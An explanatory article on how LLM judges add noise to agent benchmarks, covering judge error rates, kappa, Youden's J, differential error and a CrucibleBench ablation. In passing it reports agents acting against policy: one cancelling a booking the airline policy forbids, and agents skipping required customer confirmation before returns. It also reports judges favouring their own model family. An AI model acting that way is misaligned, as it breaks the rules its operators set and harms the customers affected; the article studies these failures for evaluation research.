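# When LLM judges add noise to agent benchmarks, and how to test for it

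## What is an LLM judge in an agent benchmark, and when is it noise?

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing language models that act through tools by looking up records, calling functions, editing files and exchanging messages with a user. Each attempt at a task, or run, produces a transcript, which is the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. A benchmark can produce thousands of transcripts, and its designers can automate the scoring in two ways. A deterministic scorer is code that applies fixed rules to a run or its final state and always returns the same score for the same input. An LLM judge is a large language model that reads a transcript and returns a label or a score. A judge that only assigns labels is also called a classifier.

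LLM judges can grade behaviour that is very hard to check with code. They also make mistakes, and on a leaderboard a judge's mistake can look exactly like a difference between two models.

### One run, from transcript to leaderboard

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. In one retail task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. Her instructions, which the agent never sees, are to ask how much each option would save and choose the one that saves more.

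When the conversation ends, code runs two checks. It compares the final database with the only outcome the task allows, in which the water bottle is returned and nothing else changes. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64", the two amounts Mei Davis asked about. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. The code doesn't check the rest of the agent's wording.

The policy also requires the customer's confirmation before a return goes through. An agent that skips this step but files the return leaves the same database as one that asks, and gets the full reward. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful run. To catch the skipped step, a scorer has to determine whether Mei Davis agreed. Customers express agreement in many ways ("ok fine", "do the bottle then"), and the basic reason to use an LLM judge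 is that string matching handles this variety badly.

In an example from *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two agents file the same bank dispute and leave identical dispute records, but only one tells the customer about a written-confirmation requirement that US banking rules oblige the bank to mention. To catch such differences, the benchmark supplements its outcome check with a process check made of coded rules and an LLM judge. Of 840 runs by seven models, 69.3% passed the outcome check and 13.8% passed both. Among the 466 runs that passed on outcome but failed on process, the judge alone rejected 329, the coded rules alone rejected 38, and both rejected 99. Most of the process failures therefore depend on the judge alone. The judge agreed with an expert reviewer on 88% of 120 development transcripts, which is decent but leaves plenty of room for error when the top two models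 differ by a single run.

Some benchmarks avoid LLM judges or use them only for some tasks. *AutomationBench* (2026) checks only the end state of each connected app, using exact string matches and structural checks, to limit how far one model's score depends on another model's judgement. The route an agent took therefore doesn't affect its score. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) also uses only the final state, and acknowledges that this overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, allows individual tasks to include a condition in plain English, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue", but its new telecom tasks use only coded assertions.

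If a benchmark adds a judge to the Mei Davis task, each aspect of behaviour the judge scores, such as task success or policy compliance, is called a dimension. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used judges to grade six dimensions: task completion, workflow adherence, tool use, compliance with guardrails, communication quality and efficiency. Its rule checker covered only whether the agent called the required tools, whether it recovered from calls to tools it didn't have, and whether the conversation reached an end. The checker could not assess whether a refusal or a transfer to a human was appropriate.

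A composite score is a weighted sum of scores on several dimensions, and the leaderboard ranks models by their average composite score. τ-bench instead multiplies its two checks, so failing either one fails the run. The judge's weight can be large. *DuMateBench* (2026) bases 30% of a task's score on a deterministic check of requirement coverage and 70% on the judged quality of the files the agent produced. *SQBench* (2026) averages an automated score with a judge's score on 107 of its 220 tasks and then subtracts penalties for risky behaviour. In *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for phone assistants, the judge counts for more on tasks that depend more on the user's personal preferences.

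Two agents attempt the Mei Davis task, with the deterministic scorer weighted at 30% and the judge at 70%. Both file the correct return, so both get 1.0 from the deterministic scorer. The judge gives Agent A 0.9 and Agent B 0.5, marking B down for skipping the confirmation. The composites are 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93 for Agent A and 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 for Agent B. The entire gap of 0.28 comes from the judge. It reflects an important failure that the database check missed if Agent B did skip the confirmation, but it is a judging error if the judge overlooked a short "yes, go ahead".

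Signal is the part of a score that reflects real differences between models. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of benchmarks for model development, defines signal more loosely, as how far apart different models' scores are, and noise as how much a model's score varies during training. That definition isn't enough when an LLM judge assigns the scores, because a judge that marks one model down for its writing style can also spread the scores apart.

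### Counting a judge's errors

To find out how often a judge is wrong, people have to label some transcripts themselves and compare their labels with the judge's. In a hypothetical example, a judge has to go through 200 transcripts from Agent A and flag the runs in which the agent skipped the confirmation.

| | Judge flags the run | Judge leaves it unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent skipped confirmation | 30 | 10 | 40 |
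| Agent got confirmation | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

Prevalence is the share of transcripts in which the behaviour truly occurs, here 40 of 200, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases the judge flags, 30 of 40, or 75%. Specificity is the share of non-cases it does not flag, 144 of 160, or 90%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same four counts but uses the false-positive rate, which is one minus specificity, or 10% here.

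Youden's J combines the two rates into a single number, sensitivity plus specificity minus one. For this judge it is 0.75 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.65. A judge with a J of zero flags runs with and without the behaviour equally often, so its flags carry no information about whether the behaviour occurred.

A leaderboard would show only that the judge flagged 46 of 200 runs, or 23%. The true rate is 20%, so the score is off by just 6 runs, or 3 percentage points, even though 26 of the 200 verdicts are wrong. The net error is small because the 16 false flags and 10 misses mostly cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) traces the bias in raw judged scores to the rates of these two kinds of error.

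### What different errors do to a ranking

Some judge error is random, meaning that the same judge can return a different verdict when it grades the same material again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of chat answers, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that pair. The median pair had a flip rate of only 4% to 6%, but one pair reached 56%. Yagubyan also shuffled which answer came first, so some of the flips may come from a preference for the first position rather than from chance. Random error mostly averages out over many tasks, but the remainder can make two models with close scores swap places on a leaderboard from one grading run to the next. More runs or repeated verdicts reduce this remaining error.

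Other error applies equally to every model. A judge can be too harsh or too lenient across the board, with the same sensitivity and specificity whichever model it grades. Laskar and colleagues scored 17 models with five judges, and the levels differ wildly: GPT-5.4 passes 33.8% of its tasks with GPT-5.5 as judge and 58.6% with Gemma-4-31B. At least one of those figures must be far from the truth. Yet all five judges put the same three models at the top, in the same order. That is roughly what shared error should look like. It makes the absolute scores untrustworthy and leaves the expected order alone as long as J is above zero, although it also squeezes the gaps between models, which makes real differences harder to see. (Five judges can share a prejudice too, so their agreement doesn't prove the order right.)

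Further down the same table, the order of two models does change with the judge. GPT-5, as judge, passes 22.6% of the runs by GPT-5 and 18.0% of those by the smaller GPT-5.4-nano. On the same transcripts, Gemma-4-31B passes 35.6% and 41.4%, respectively. Gemini-2.5-Pro also ranks GPT-5 slightly ahead, so GPT-5's ranking isn't necessarily due to favouring its own work. Random verdict flips might explain part of the reversal. If they don't explain all of it, at least one of these judges has differential error, which is error whose rate depends on the model under evaluation.

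Differential error is the dangerous kind for a leaderboard because it can make equally bad agents look different. Suppose Agent B also skipped the confirmation in 40 of its 200 runs, the same number as Agent A. Agent B writes in a smoother style, and the judge flags only 24 of the 40 true cases and 8 of the 160 others. That makes 32 flags, or 16%, against Agent A's 23%, so Agent B appears 7 points more compliant. Running more tasks won't help, because it shrinks the error bars without removing the false gap.

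*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) derives the general rule that the error in the measured difference between two groups equals the difference between their net errors. A group's net error is its false positives minus its false negatives, as a share of all cases. Agent A's net error is +3 points and Agent B's is (8 − 16)/200, or −4 points, which gives the 7 points above.

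Crayton's data compare prompts rather than models, but the same algebra applies. In an audit of 288 responses, an automatic scorer reached an F1 of 0.916 (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect), but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. With only 48 responses per prompt, these rates are imprecise, and a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that they were all equal. Stronger evidence comes from a separate set of 300 matched cases, where the scorer's labels gave a difference of 9.3 points between two prompts and the reference rater's gave 2.3. The reference rater was also a language model, so even this comparison shows only how far the scorer departs from another judge.

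A judge can also be moderately informative about one model and close to useless about another on the same subject. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology exam questions. Its J was 0.382 on the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.094 on those from Gemma 3 12B, where the interval included zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a possible explanation. Judges inflated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would make the same mistake, and they understated the accuracy of stronger models. In both studies, the judge had to know the answer to the question. The gaps could be smaller, or just different, when the judge has to check whether a customer said yes.

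### The same answer again, and the right answer

A judge is reliable if it gives the same answer when run again, and valid if it gives the right answer. Reliability is much easier to test, because a designer only has to run the judge twice and compute its self-agreement, which requires no human labels.

A judge that repeats its verdicts consistently isn't necessarily accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes a judge that compares two responses and always picks the first. It agrees with itself perfectly, but its verdicts don't depend on which response is better. Real judges can have a similar bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 on test-retest reliability but markedly preferred one position.

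*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found a similar split on agent transcripts. Over 2,160 runs of τ²-bench tasks, an LLM judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's database scoring on only 56.2% of runs. In one run, a customer asked for a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. The agent canceled the booking anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run. Database scoring has blind spots too, as the Mei Davis task shows, so the 56.2% doesn't directly measure the judge's validity. But the judge was plainly wrong about that cancellation, and it would very probably have given the same verdict if asked again.

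A raw agreement figure like 56.2% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two raters would agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose a human and a judge label the same 100 transcripts, and each marks 50 as compliant and 50 as non-compliant. They agree on 80, so Po = 0.80. If they labelled independently at those rates, they would both say "compliant" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the transcripts and both say "non-compliant" on another 0.25, so Pe = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

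In the study by Laskar and colleagues, five strong models judged the same support transcripts. Their kappa on the pass/fail verdict averaged 0.524 across the ten possible pairs, only a little more than halfway from chance agreement to perfect agreement. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons, and report that raw agreement with human labels exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. The best judge had raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Chance probably doesn't explain that whole gap, because raw agreement of 0.849 on an evenly balanced two-way label would give a kappa of about 0.70. The raw figure excludes comparisons that the human raters called ties, which may explain some of the rest. Kappa also depends on how common each label is, so it can be low for a rare behaviour even when two raters agree on nearly every transcript.

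## What happened when one benchmark removed its judge-dependent scores?

CrucibleBench is a small agent benchmark, released in 2026, that a group of friends built in their spare time to test whether an old-fashioned text game could be used to evaluate language models. They spent about $99 on model calls. When they dropped the two scoring dimensions that relied on an LLM judge, they were surprised to see one leading model fall from third place to ninth. *Old Worlds for New Agents*, the project's website, presents this as evidence that a judge can reorder a leaderboard unnoticed. The ranking did change, but it is much less clear whether the judge's errors caused the change.

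### The game and its four scores

The game is a MUD (multi-user dungeon), a type of persistent text world from the early internet, although here each model plays alone. It has 12 rooms, 14 items, 7 types of command and 4 characters. Each character has a trust level and a suspicion level between 0 and 100, which rise and fall depending on what the model says to them. A model gets 50 turns to reach one of two social objectives, such as winning the trust of the Watch (the town guard) or identifying a character in disguise. Only the model is told its objective.

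In one run, GPT-5.4 found a signet ring in the barracks, gave it to the captain of the Watch and asked to be recommended as a recruit. The captain's trust reached the required 75 on turn 14, which completed the objective. OLMo 3.1 32B, the weakest model, greeted guards who weren't there, tried to start a conversation with a crystal, and spent its last 15 turns talking to the captain without success.

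The team ran 13 models. Each played both objectives with 5 random seeds and 5 repetitions per seed, for 50 runs per model and 650 in total. Scores range from 1 to 5 on four dimensions: goal pursuit, social adaptation, world grounding and strategic sophistication. Code alone computes world grounding, and most of the other components come directly from the game's state. But two of the four dimensions depend heavily on a classifier, Google's Gemini Flash Lite. It labels the intent and sentiment of the model's lines of dialogue and flags direct probes, which are lines that openly try to elicit what the objective requires.

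### Checking the classifier against a second judge

The team had a second judge label the dialogue too. On intent, the two judges chose the same label only 18.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.11. Rearranging the kappa formula gives the agreement that chance alone would produce:

Pe = (Po − κ) / (1 − κ)

For intent, the chance-corrected agreement is (0.189 − 0.11) / 0.89, or about 9%. The judges agreed more often than chance would predict, but they still disagreed on about four lines out of five.

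Sentiment is rated on a scale, so the team used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) instead of kappa. The ICC is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the things rated, rather than from disagreement between raters and random error. The ICC for sentiment was 0.55, which is mediocre but was the best of the three results. It means that a little over half of the variation came from differences between the dialogues.

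Judge agreement was worst on probe detection, at 50.3% with a kappa of 0.04. These figures imply chance agreement of (0.503 − 0.04) / 0.96, or about 0.48, so the judges agreed only about two percentage points more often than chance. The behaviour being rare can't explain the low kappa, because raw agreement would then be high.

The chance agreement of 0.48 also means that one judge labeled most lines as probes and the other did not. On a yes-or-no label, chance agreement can fall below 0.5 only if one judge flags more than half of the lines and the other flags fewer than half. For example, flag rates of 60% and 41% give 0.6 × 0.41 + 0.4 × 0.59 ≈ 0.48.

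Agreement also ranged from 21.7% to 84.8%, depending on which model was playing. This range must refer to probe detection, since overall agreement on intent was 18.9%, which is below the bottom of the range. Two judges who flag lines at the same rate should agree on at least half of them even if they flag at random, so at 21.7% the judges almost certainly flagged that model's lines at very different rates. That looks more like a difference in how they defined a probe than like random error. The 84.8% may be less reassuring than it seems, because two judges can easily agree about a model that hardly ever probes.

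A kappa of 0.04 is strong evidence that the label barely works, so CrucibleBench goes too far in describing the aggregate reliability statistics as "silent" about all this. In *Can a MUD evaluate LLMs?*, the Hacker News post that announced the project, Davisb135 makes the narrower point that the overall kappa showed that the instrument was noisy but not which models the noise affected. The team recommends that benchmarks report an agreement figure for each model, which is easy to add and sensible whatever the ablation turns out to mean.

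### The ranking with and without the classifier

A judge ablation recomputes a ranking without the judge-dependent dimensions. CrucibleBench published both versions:

| Model | Full score (rank) | Reduced score (rank) | Change in score | Objective completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.07 (1) | 3.88 (5) | −0.19 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.93 (2) | 3.93 (3) | 0.00 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.91 (3) | 3.71 (9) | −0.20 | 48% |
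| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.89 (4) | 4.04 (1) | +0.15 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.88 (5=) | 3.80 (7) | −0.08 | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.88 (5=) | 3.91 (4) | +0.03 | 38% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.85 (7) | 4.00 (2) | +0.15 | 22% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 3.81 (8) | 3.81 (6) | 0.00 | 30% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 3.72 (9) | 3.73 (8) | +0.01 | 40% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.69 (10) | 3.44 (12) | −0.25 | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.61 (11) | 3.60 (11) | −0.01 | 24% |
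| Grok 4 | 3.48 (12) | 3.61 (10) | +0.13 | 32% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 1.93 (13) | 2.01 (13) | +0.08 | 4% |

The team reports a Spearman rank correlation of 0.70 between the two orderings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Much of that correlation comes from the models at the bottom of the table. OLMo is last by a wide margin in both orderings, and without it the correlation drops to roughly 0.63. Among the eight models with the highest full scores, the correlation is close to zero, so a model's position in the first ranking doesn't help predict its position in the second.

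However, only 0.12 points separate second place from eighth on the full score, so losing 0.20 points was enough to drop Gemini 3.1 Pro six places. With 50 runs per model, the confidence intervals of the top eight overlap substantially, and the team calls the rankings exploratory.

To test whether the shifts came from luck in which scenarios came up, the team used a paired block bootstrap, which redraws groups of runs at random many times and recomputes both rankings each time. Six models moved by more than this sampling noise at the 90% level. Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4 went up, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 went down. About one of the 13 models might pass at that level by chance, so six is hard to dismiss, but the bootstrap is less reliable with only ten combinations of seed and objective.

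Switching from one scoring to the other can have a fairly clear effect even when the top models' intervals overlap and their order is uncertain under either scoring. Both rankings use the same runs, so an easy scenario tends to raise a model's score in both and largely cancels out of the difference between them.

### Did the classifier's errors cause the shifts?

The bootstrap shows that removing two dimensions changed some models' rankings. This doesn't establish that the two dimensions were badly measured, because removing perfectly measured dimensions would change rankings too.

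Gemini 3.1 Pro has a full score of 3.91 and a reduced score, without the judged part, of 3.71. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has 3.89 and 4.04. Suppose, for simplicity, that the full score is an even average of the reduced score and the judged part. Gemini's judged part must then be 2 × 3.91 − 3.71 = 4.11, and Sonnet's must be 2 × 3.89 − 4.04 = 3.74. Gemini leads by 0.37 on the judged part and Sonnet leads by 0.33 on the rest, so Gemini is 0.02 ahead overall but falls well behind when the judged part is removed. The arithmetic would be the same if Gemini really were better at what the judged dimensions describe. Distinguishing that from judge noise requires comparing the ablation with the removal of other dimensions, or with some outside measure of quality.

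The success rates offer a crude version of such a measure, and they fit poorly with the team's interpretation. The three models that clearly fell had completed their objectives in 68%, 48% and 40% of runs, compared with 24%, 22% and 32% for the three that clearly rose. Across all 13 models, the success rate has a rank correlation of about 0.42 with the full score and about −0.09 with the reduced score. The reduced ranking puts two models that fail in more than three-quarters of their runs above GPT-5.4, which succeeds in two-thirds of its runs. The ablation appears to have removed something related to completing the task.

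The audit doesn't settle the matter, because two judges who disagree can't show which of them is wrong. Some rough algebra narrows it down a little. If half of the lines really are probes and the two judges err independently, their agreement above chance equals half the product of their Youden's J values:

Po − Pe = ½ × J₁ × J₂

The left side is about 0.02, so the product of the two judges' J values is about 0.04. That could come from two poor judges with a J of 0.2 each, or from an excellent judge with a J of 0.9 and another with a J just under 0.05. On these assumptions, at least one judge was nearly useless at spotting probes, but it could have been the second judge rather than the classifier. Human labels on a few hundred lines would help considerably in finding out which, but the study had no human raters.

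Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that fell furthest in rank, comes from the same family as the classifier, Gemini Flash Lite, which may have favoured it. Davisb135 rightly calls this "just one observation", not proof of bias. If family made no difference, Gemini 3.1 Pro would still have had about a 1 in 13 chance of being the biggest mover. It was also the only Gemini model in the line-up, so there was no second one to check. Mistral Large 3 lost more points (0.25 against 0.20) and GPT-5.4 lost almost as many, though neither is related to the classifier. Mistral fell just two places because it had fewer close rivals to fall behind.

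### A judge inside the game

In CrucibleBench, success isn't independent of the judge, so the success rates are weaker evidence in the judge's favour. Most judges read a transcript after the run ends, when their mistakes can affect the score but not the agent. CrucibleBench's classifier works during the run, and its labels are also used to update the characters' trust and suspicion.

A judge's mistake can contribute to a failed objective even when code scores the outcome. Suppose a model politely asks the captain how someone might join the Watch, and the classifier wrongly labels the line as a blunt probe. The captain's suspicion goes up, or his trust fails to rise, and his next reply is cooler, which makes the conversation harder for the model. It may try again in different words, use up its turns and never reach a trust level of 75. Code then correctly records a failed objective.

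A classifier biased toward a model's way of talking would raise both that model's judged scores and its chance of success. This could explain why the models that did well on the judged dimensions also completed more objectives, but so could real social skill. The published scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, so the success rates don't establish whether the classifier is biased.

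The same problem affects measures that appear not to depend on a judge. CrucibleBench uses code to detect dialogue looping, which it defines as eight or more attempts to talk to one character in a run, and finds it in 14% to 66% of runs by the frontier models. But how often a model has to go back to the captain depends partly on how the classifier interpreted its earlier lines. Attempts to talk to someone who isn't in the room are a cleaner measure, because the game can detect them without interpreting dialogue. Grok 4 was the only frontier model that made such attempts often, in 12% of runs. The team accurately calls the reduced score "classifier-minimized", since the classifier no longer contributes to it directly but still influences the game.

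This also limits what the saved runs can show. When the team reran the scoring code on the stored labels, it reproduced every number exactly, which rules out a bookkeeping bug but doesn't show that the labels were correct. Relabelling all 650 transcripts with a better judge would improve the two judged dimensions but nothing else, because the captain has already reacted to the old labels and the model to the captain.

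To find out how the classifier affected the ranking, someone would have to replay the games with the same models and seeds but a different classifier, or with coded rules for trust and suspicion. A new benchmark could guard against this problem with less work by ensuring that the model that labels dialogue for the score doesn't affect how the characters respond. Davisb135 says that the group is considering multiple judges, human baselines and a larger world for its next phase. Multiple judges would help with the labels, but if their combined verdict still sets the captain's mood, their shared mistakes will affect the runs.

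## How does judge error hide or invent differences between models?

Suppose two agents work through the Mei Davis task and others like it. The careful agent skips the customer's confirmation in 2% of its runs, and the careless agent in 6%. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 reads 1,000 transcripts from each. The judge's J is 0.75, higher than any value Fiedler measured on exam questions.

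The careful agent skips the confirmation in 20 of its 1,000 runs, and the judge flags 16 of these. The judge also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 runs, or 49, for a total of 65 (6.5%). For the careless agent, the judge flags 48 of the 60 true cases and wrongly flags 47 of the other 940 runs, for a total of 95 (9.5%). The careless agent skips the confirmation three times as often, but its flag rate is only about one and a half times as high.

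### Why the gap shrinks

Write x for the true rate. The judge flags true cases at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and non-cases at a rate of one minus its specificity, so

observed rate = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

Collecting the terms in x gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + J × x

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, take this equation from the older statistics of measurement error, which medical researchers use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The first term is a floor. Here the judge would flag 5% of runs even if neither agent ever skipped a confirmation. If the judge has the same error rates for both agents, the floor cancels when one observed rate is subtracted from the other:

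observed gap = J × true gap

With a J of 0.75, a true gap of 4 points is measured as 0.75 × 4 = 3 points. The ratio between the two models' rates is distorted more than the gap, because the false-positive floor raises both rates. If J is zero, the gap disappears, and if J is negative, the gap changes sign.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) derive the same result in *Balanced Accuracy*. They conclude that designers should choose judges by J or by balanced accuracy, which equals (J + 1)/2 and so ranks judges in the same order. In 100,000 simulated cases, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest plain accuracy.

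The gap predicted from a judge's average J can still be too large. When two agents attempt the same tasks, only the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails contribute to the true difference, so the relevant J is the one for those tasks. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured this on AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent transcripts with expert labels. J was 0.55 on the tasks where two agents' outcomes differed and 0.67 on the rest. Li warns that the expert labels may also contain more mistakes on the tasks where outcomes differed, which would make the judges look worse there than they are.

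### What the shrinkage costs in runs

A smaller gap takes more runs to detect. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of declaring one when none exists. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed per model is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With perfect labels, the rates are 2% and 6%, and n is about 370. With the judge's labels, the rates are 6.5% and 9.5%, and n is about 1,280, nearly three and a half times as large. The gap shrinks to three-quarters of its size, which multiplies n by 1/0.75², or about 1.8. The false flags also add variance, which multiplies n by a further 1.9.

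The second factor is a reason not to choose a judge for a rare behaviour by J alone. Collot and colleagues compare two judges of safety violations. They prefer Judge A, which has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85 (J = 0.61), to Judge B, which has a sensitivity of 0.57 and a specificity of 0.92 (J = 0.49). But telling the careful agent from the careless one would take about 3,790 runs per model with Judge A and about 3,660 with Judge B. Judge A preserves more of the gap between the agents, but its additional false alarms cancel that advantage.

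### When the error rates differ between agents

All of this assumes equal error rates, and Collot and colleagues list that assumption among their limitations. Keep the sensitivity at 0.80 for everyone and change the specificity for one agent only:

| Result | True rates | Specificity | Observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap shrinks | 2% and 6% | 0.95 and 0.95 | 6.5% and 9.5% |
| Gap disappears | 2% and 6% | 0.92 and 0.95 | 9.4% and 9.5% |
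| Gap reverses | 2% and 6% | 0.90 and 0.95 | 11.4% and 9.5% |
| Gap appears from nothing | 2% and 2% | 0.95 and 0.92 | 6.5% and 9.4% |

A three-point drop in specificity is enough to hide the difference between the two agents. The last row is the most worrying for a benchmark designer because its observed rates are almost identical to those in the first row, so a leaderboard reader can't tell a real threefold difference from the effect of a judge that scores one agent lower because of its phrasing.

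In Li's general form, the observed gap is J times the true gap plus a differential term. The order can flip only if the differential term is larger than J times the true gap and has the opposite sign. In the third row, the judge's false-positive rate is 5 points higher for the careful agent and applies to 98% of its runs, so the differential term is 4.9 points. J times the true gap is only 3 points, so the careful agent appears 1.9 points behind.

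When a behaviour is rare, unequal specificity distorts the comparison between agents far more than unequal sensitivity, because nearly every run lacks the behaviour. For unequal sensitivity to erase the same gap, the judge would have to catch only 30% of the careless agent's true cases but 80% of the careful agent's.

When the labelled outcome is common, the judge's rate of missing it matters more. In Fiedler's biology questions, both models answered more than 70% correctly, and Mistral Large recognised 98.8% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw judge scores put it 12.7 points behind (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). On maths questions the models were 0.3 points apart, but the same judge put Gemma 4.6 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero.

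Those narrow intervals show why extra runs don't help. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.90 for the careful agent. With 200 runs per agent, the leaderboard still has about a 27% chance of ranking the two agents correctly by luck, but with 2,000 runs that chance falls to about 2.5%.

### Where unequal error comes from

A judge can bias a comparison between agents without knowing which agent it is grading, if it grades some kinds of transcript less accurately than others and the agents differ in the kinds they produce. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, which they did not rerun. In that analysis, a GPT-4o judge recognised 88.4% of successes among the shortest third of transcripts and 36.4% among the longest. Two other judges showed a similar drop.

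Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their runs, but four-fifths of one agent's successes are short and four-fifths of the other's are long. At those sensitivities, the judge would credit the first with successes in 39% of its runs and the second in 23%, before counting false positives. The drop in sensitivity on long runs may not be caused by length, since long runs are often hard ones, but the effect on the ranking is the same. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts would not reliably help. As Ameur and colleagues point out, voting pushes the judge further toward whichever answer it already tends to give on a transcript, so the bias can grow or shrink.

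In Li's main experiment, three judge models read patches by 35 coding agents for 250 software issues, without seeing whether the patches passed the tests. GPT-6 Sol, the strictest judge, accepted between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed patches, depending on the agent, and Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted between 7.5% and 95%. Some of that range is chance, because the best agents had few failed patches. But when Li compared agents on the same issues, the judges still accepted the stronger agents' failed patches more often, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 between an agent's solve rate and how often the judges accepted its failed patches.

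One plausible explanation is that strong agents write wrong patches that look right. The tests might also contribute: if they sometimes reject a correct patch, a strong agent's "failures" will include more patches that work, and a judge that accepts them is correct. Li had another model check a sample of the disagreements, but human review of the patches was still pending.

Differential error that favours the stronger agent widens a true gap, so it can make a judge look more discerning than its J would suggest. This becomes a problem when the gap is small. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a high-effort successor, for example, the tests showed a change of −0.4 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the change was an improvement of 8.0 points, and with GPT-6 Sol it was 9.6. Both judges' intervals excluded zero.

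On τ-bench, one of Li's judges reversed a nine-point difference in reward between two customer-service agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the reward ignores. The reversal isn't clearly a mistake, because the reward also ignores skipped confirmations, and a judge that disagrees with it may be measuring something the designers care about.

Favouritism toward a judge's own model is the best-known cause of unequal error, but the strongest evidence for it comes from outside agent benchmarks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher among eight candidates than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma judges tended to overrate Gemma models on HealthBench, a medical benchmark graded against rubrics. The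 small Gemma-4B overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points, while Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or their family. The bias was comparatively low on rubrics about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

The evidence from agent transcripts is more mixed. Li made 14 comparisons on AgentRewardBench between judges and agents from the same family. Two showed the judge favoring its own family, one showed the opposite, and the other 11 were inconclusive. Checking that the judge and agents come from different companies is therefore sensible but far from sufficient.

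### How a judged dimension acts on a composite score

A dimension influences a ranking through its weight multiplied by its spread between models. The weight alone can be very misleading. In this hypothetical benchmark, code scores the first two dimensions and a judge scores the third:

| Dimension | Weight | Agent A | Agent B | Effect on the composite gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.4 | 62% | 58% | A gains 1.6 points |
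| Valid tool calls | 0.4 | 99% | 99% | None |
| Policy compliance (judged) | 0.2 | 60% | 75% | B gains 3.0 points |

Agent B wins by 1.4 points, 77.8 to 76.4. The judged dimension has the smallest weight but decides the result, because its scores are spread much more widely than those on the other dimensions. If the 15-point difference is real, the weighting is working as the designer intended, but if it comes from differential error, Agent B wins because of the judge's mistakes.

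The valid tool calls are a saturated dimension, one on which almost every model scores near the top. It takes up 40% of the weight and separates nobody, so a 4-point lead in task success turns into 1.6 points on the leaderboard. This dilution doesn't change the order, since dropping the dimension and rescaling the other weights would widen every gap by the same factor. But it does disguise how much depends on the judge. A designer might reassure users that code determines 80% of the score, when the judged dimension holds a third of the weight that can actually move a ranking. (A similar mismatch is possible whenever closely packed models change places after an ablation, as they did on CrucibleBench.)

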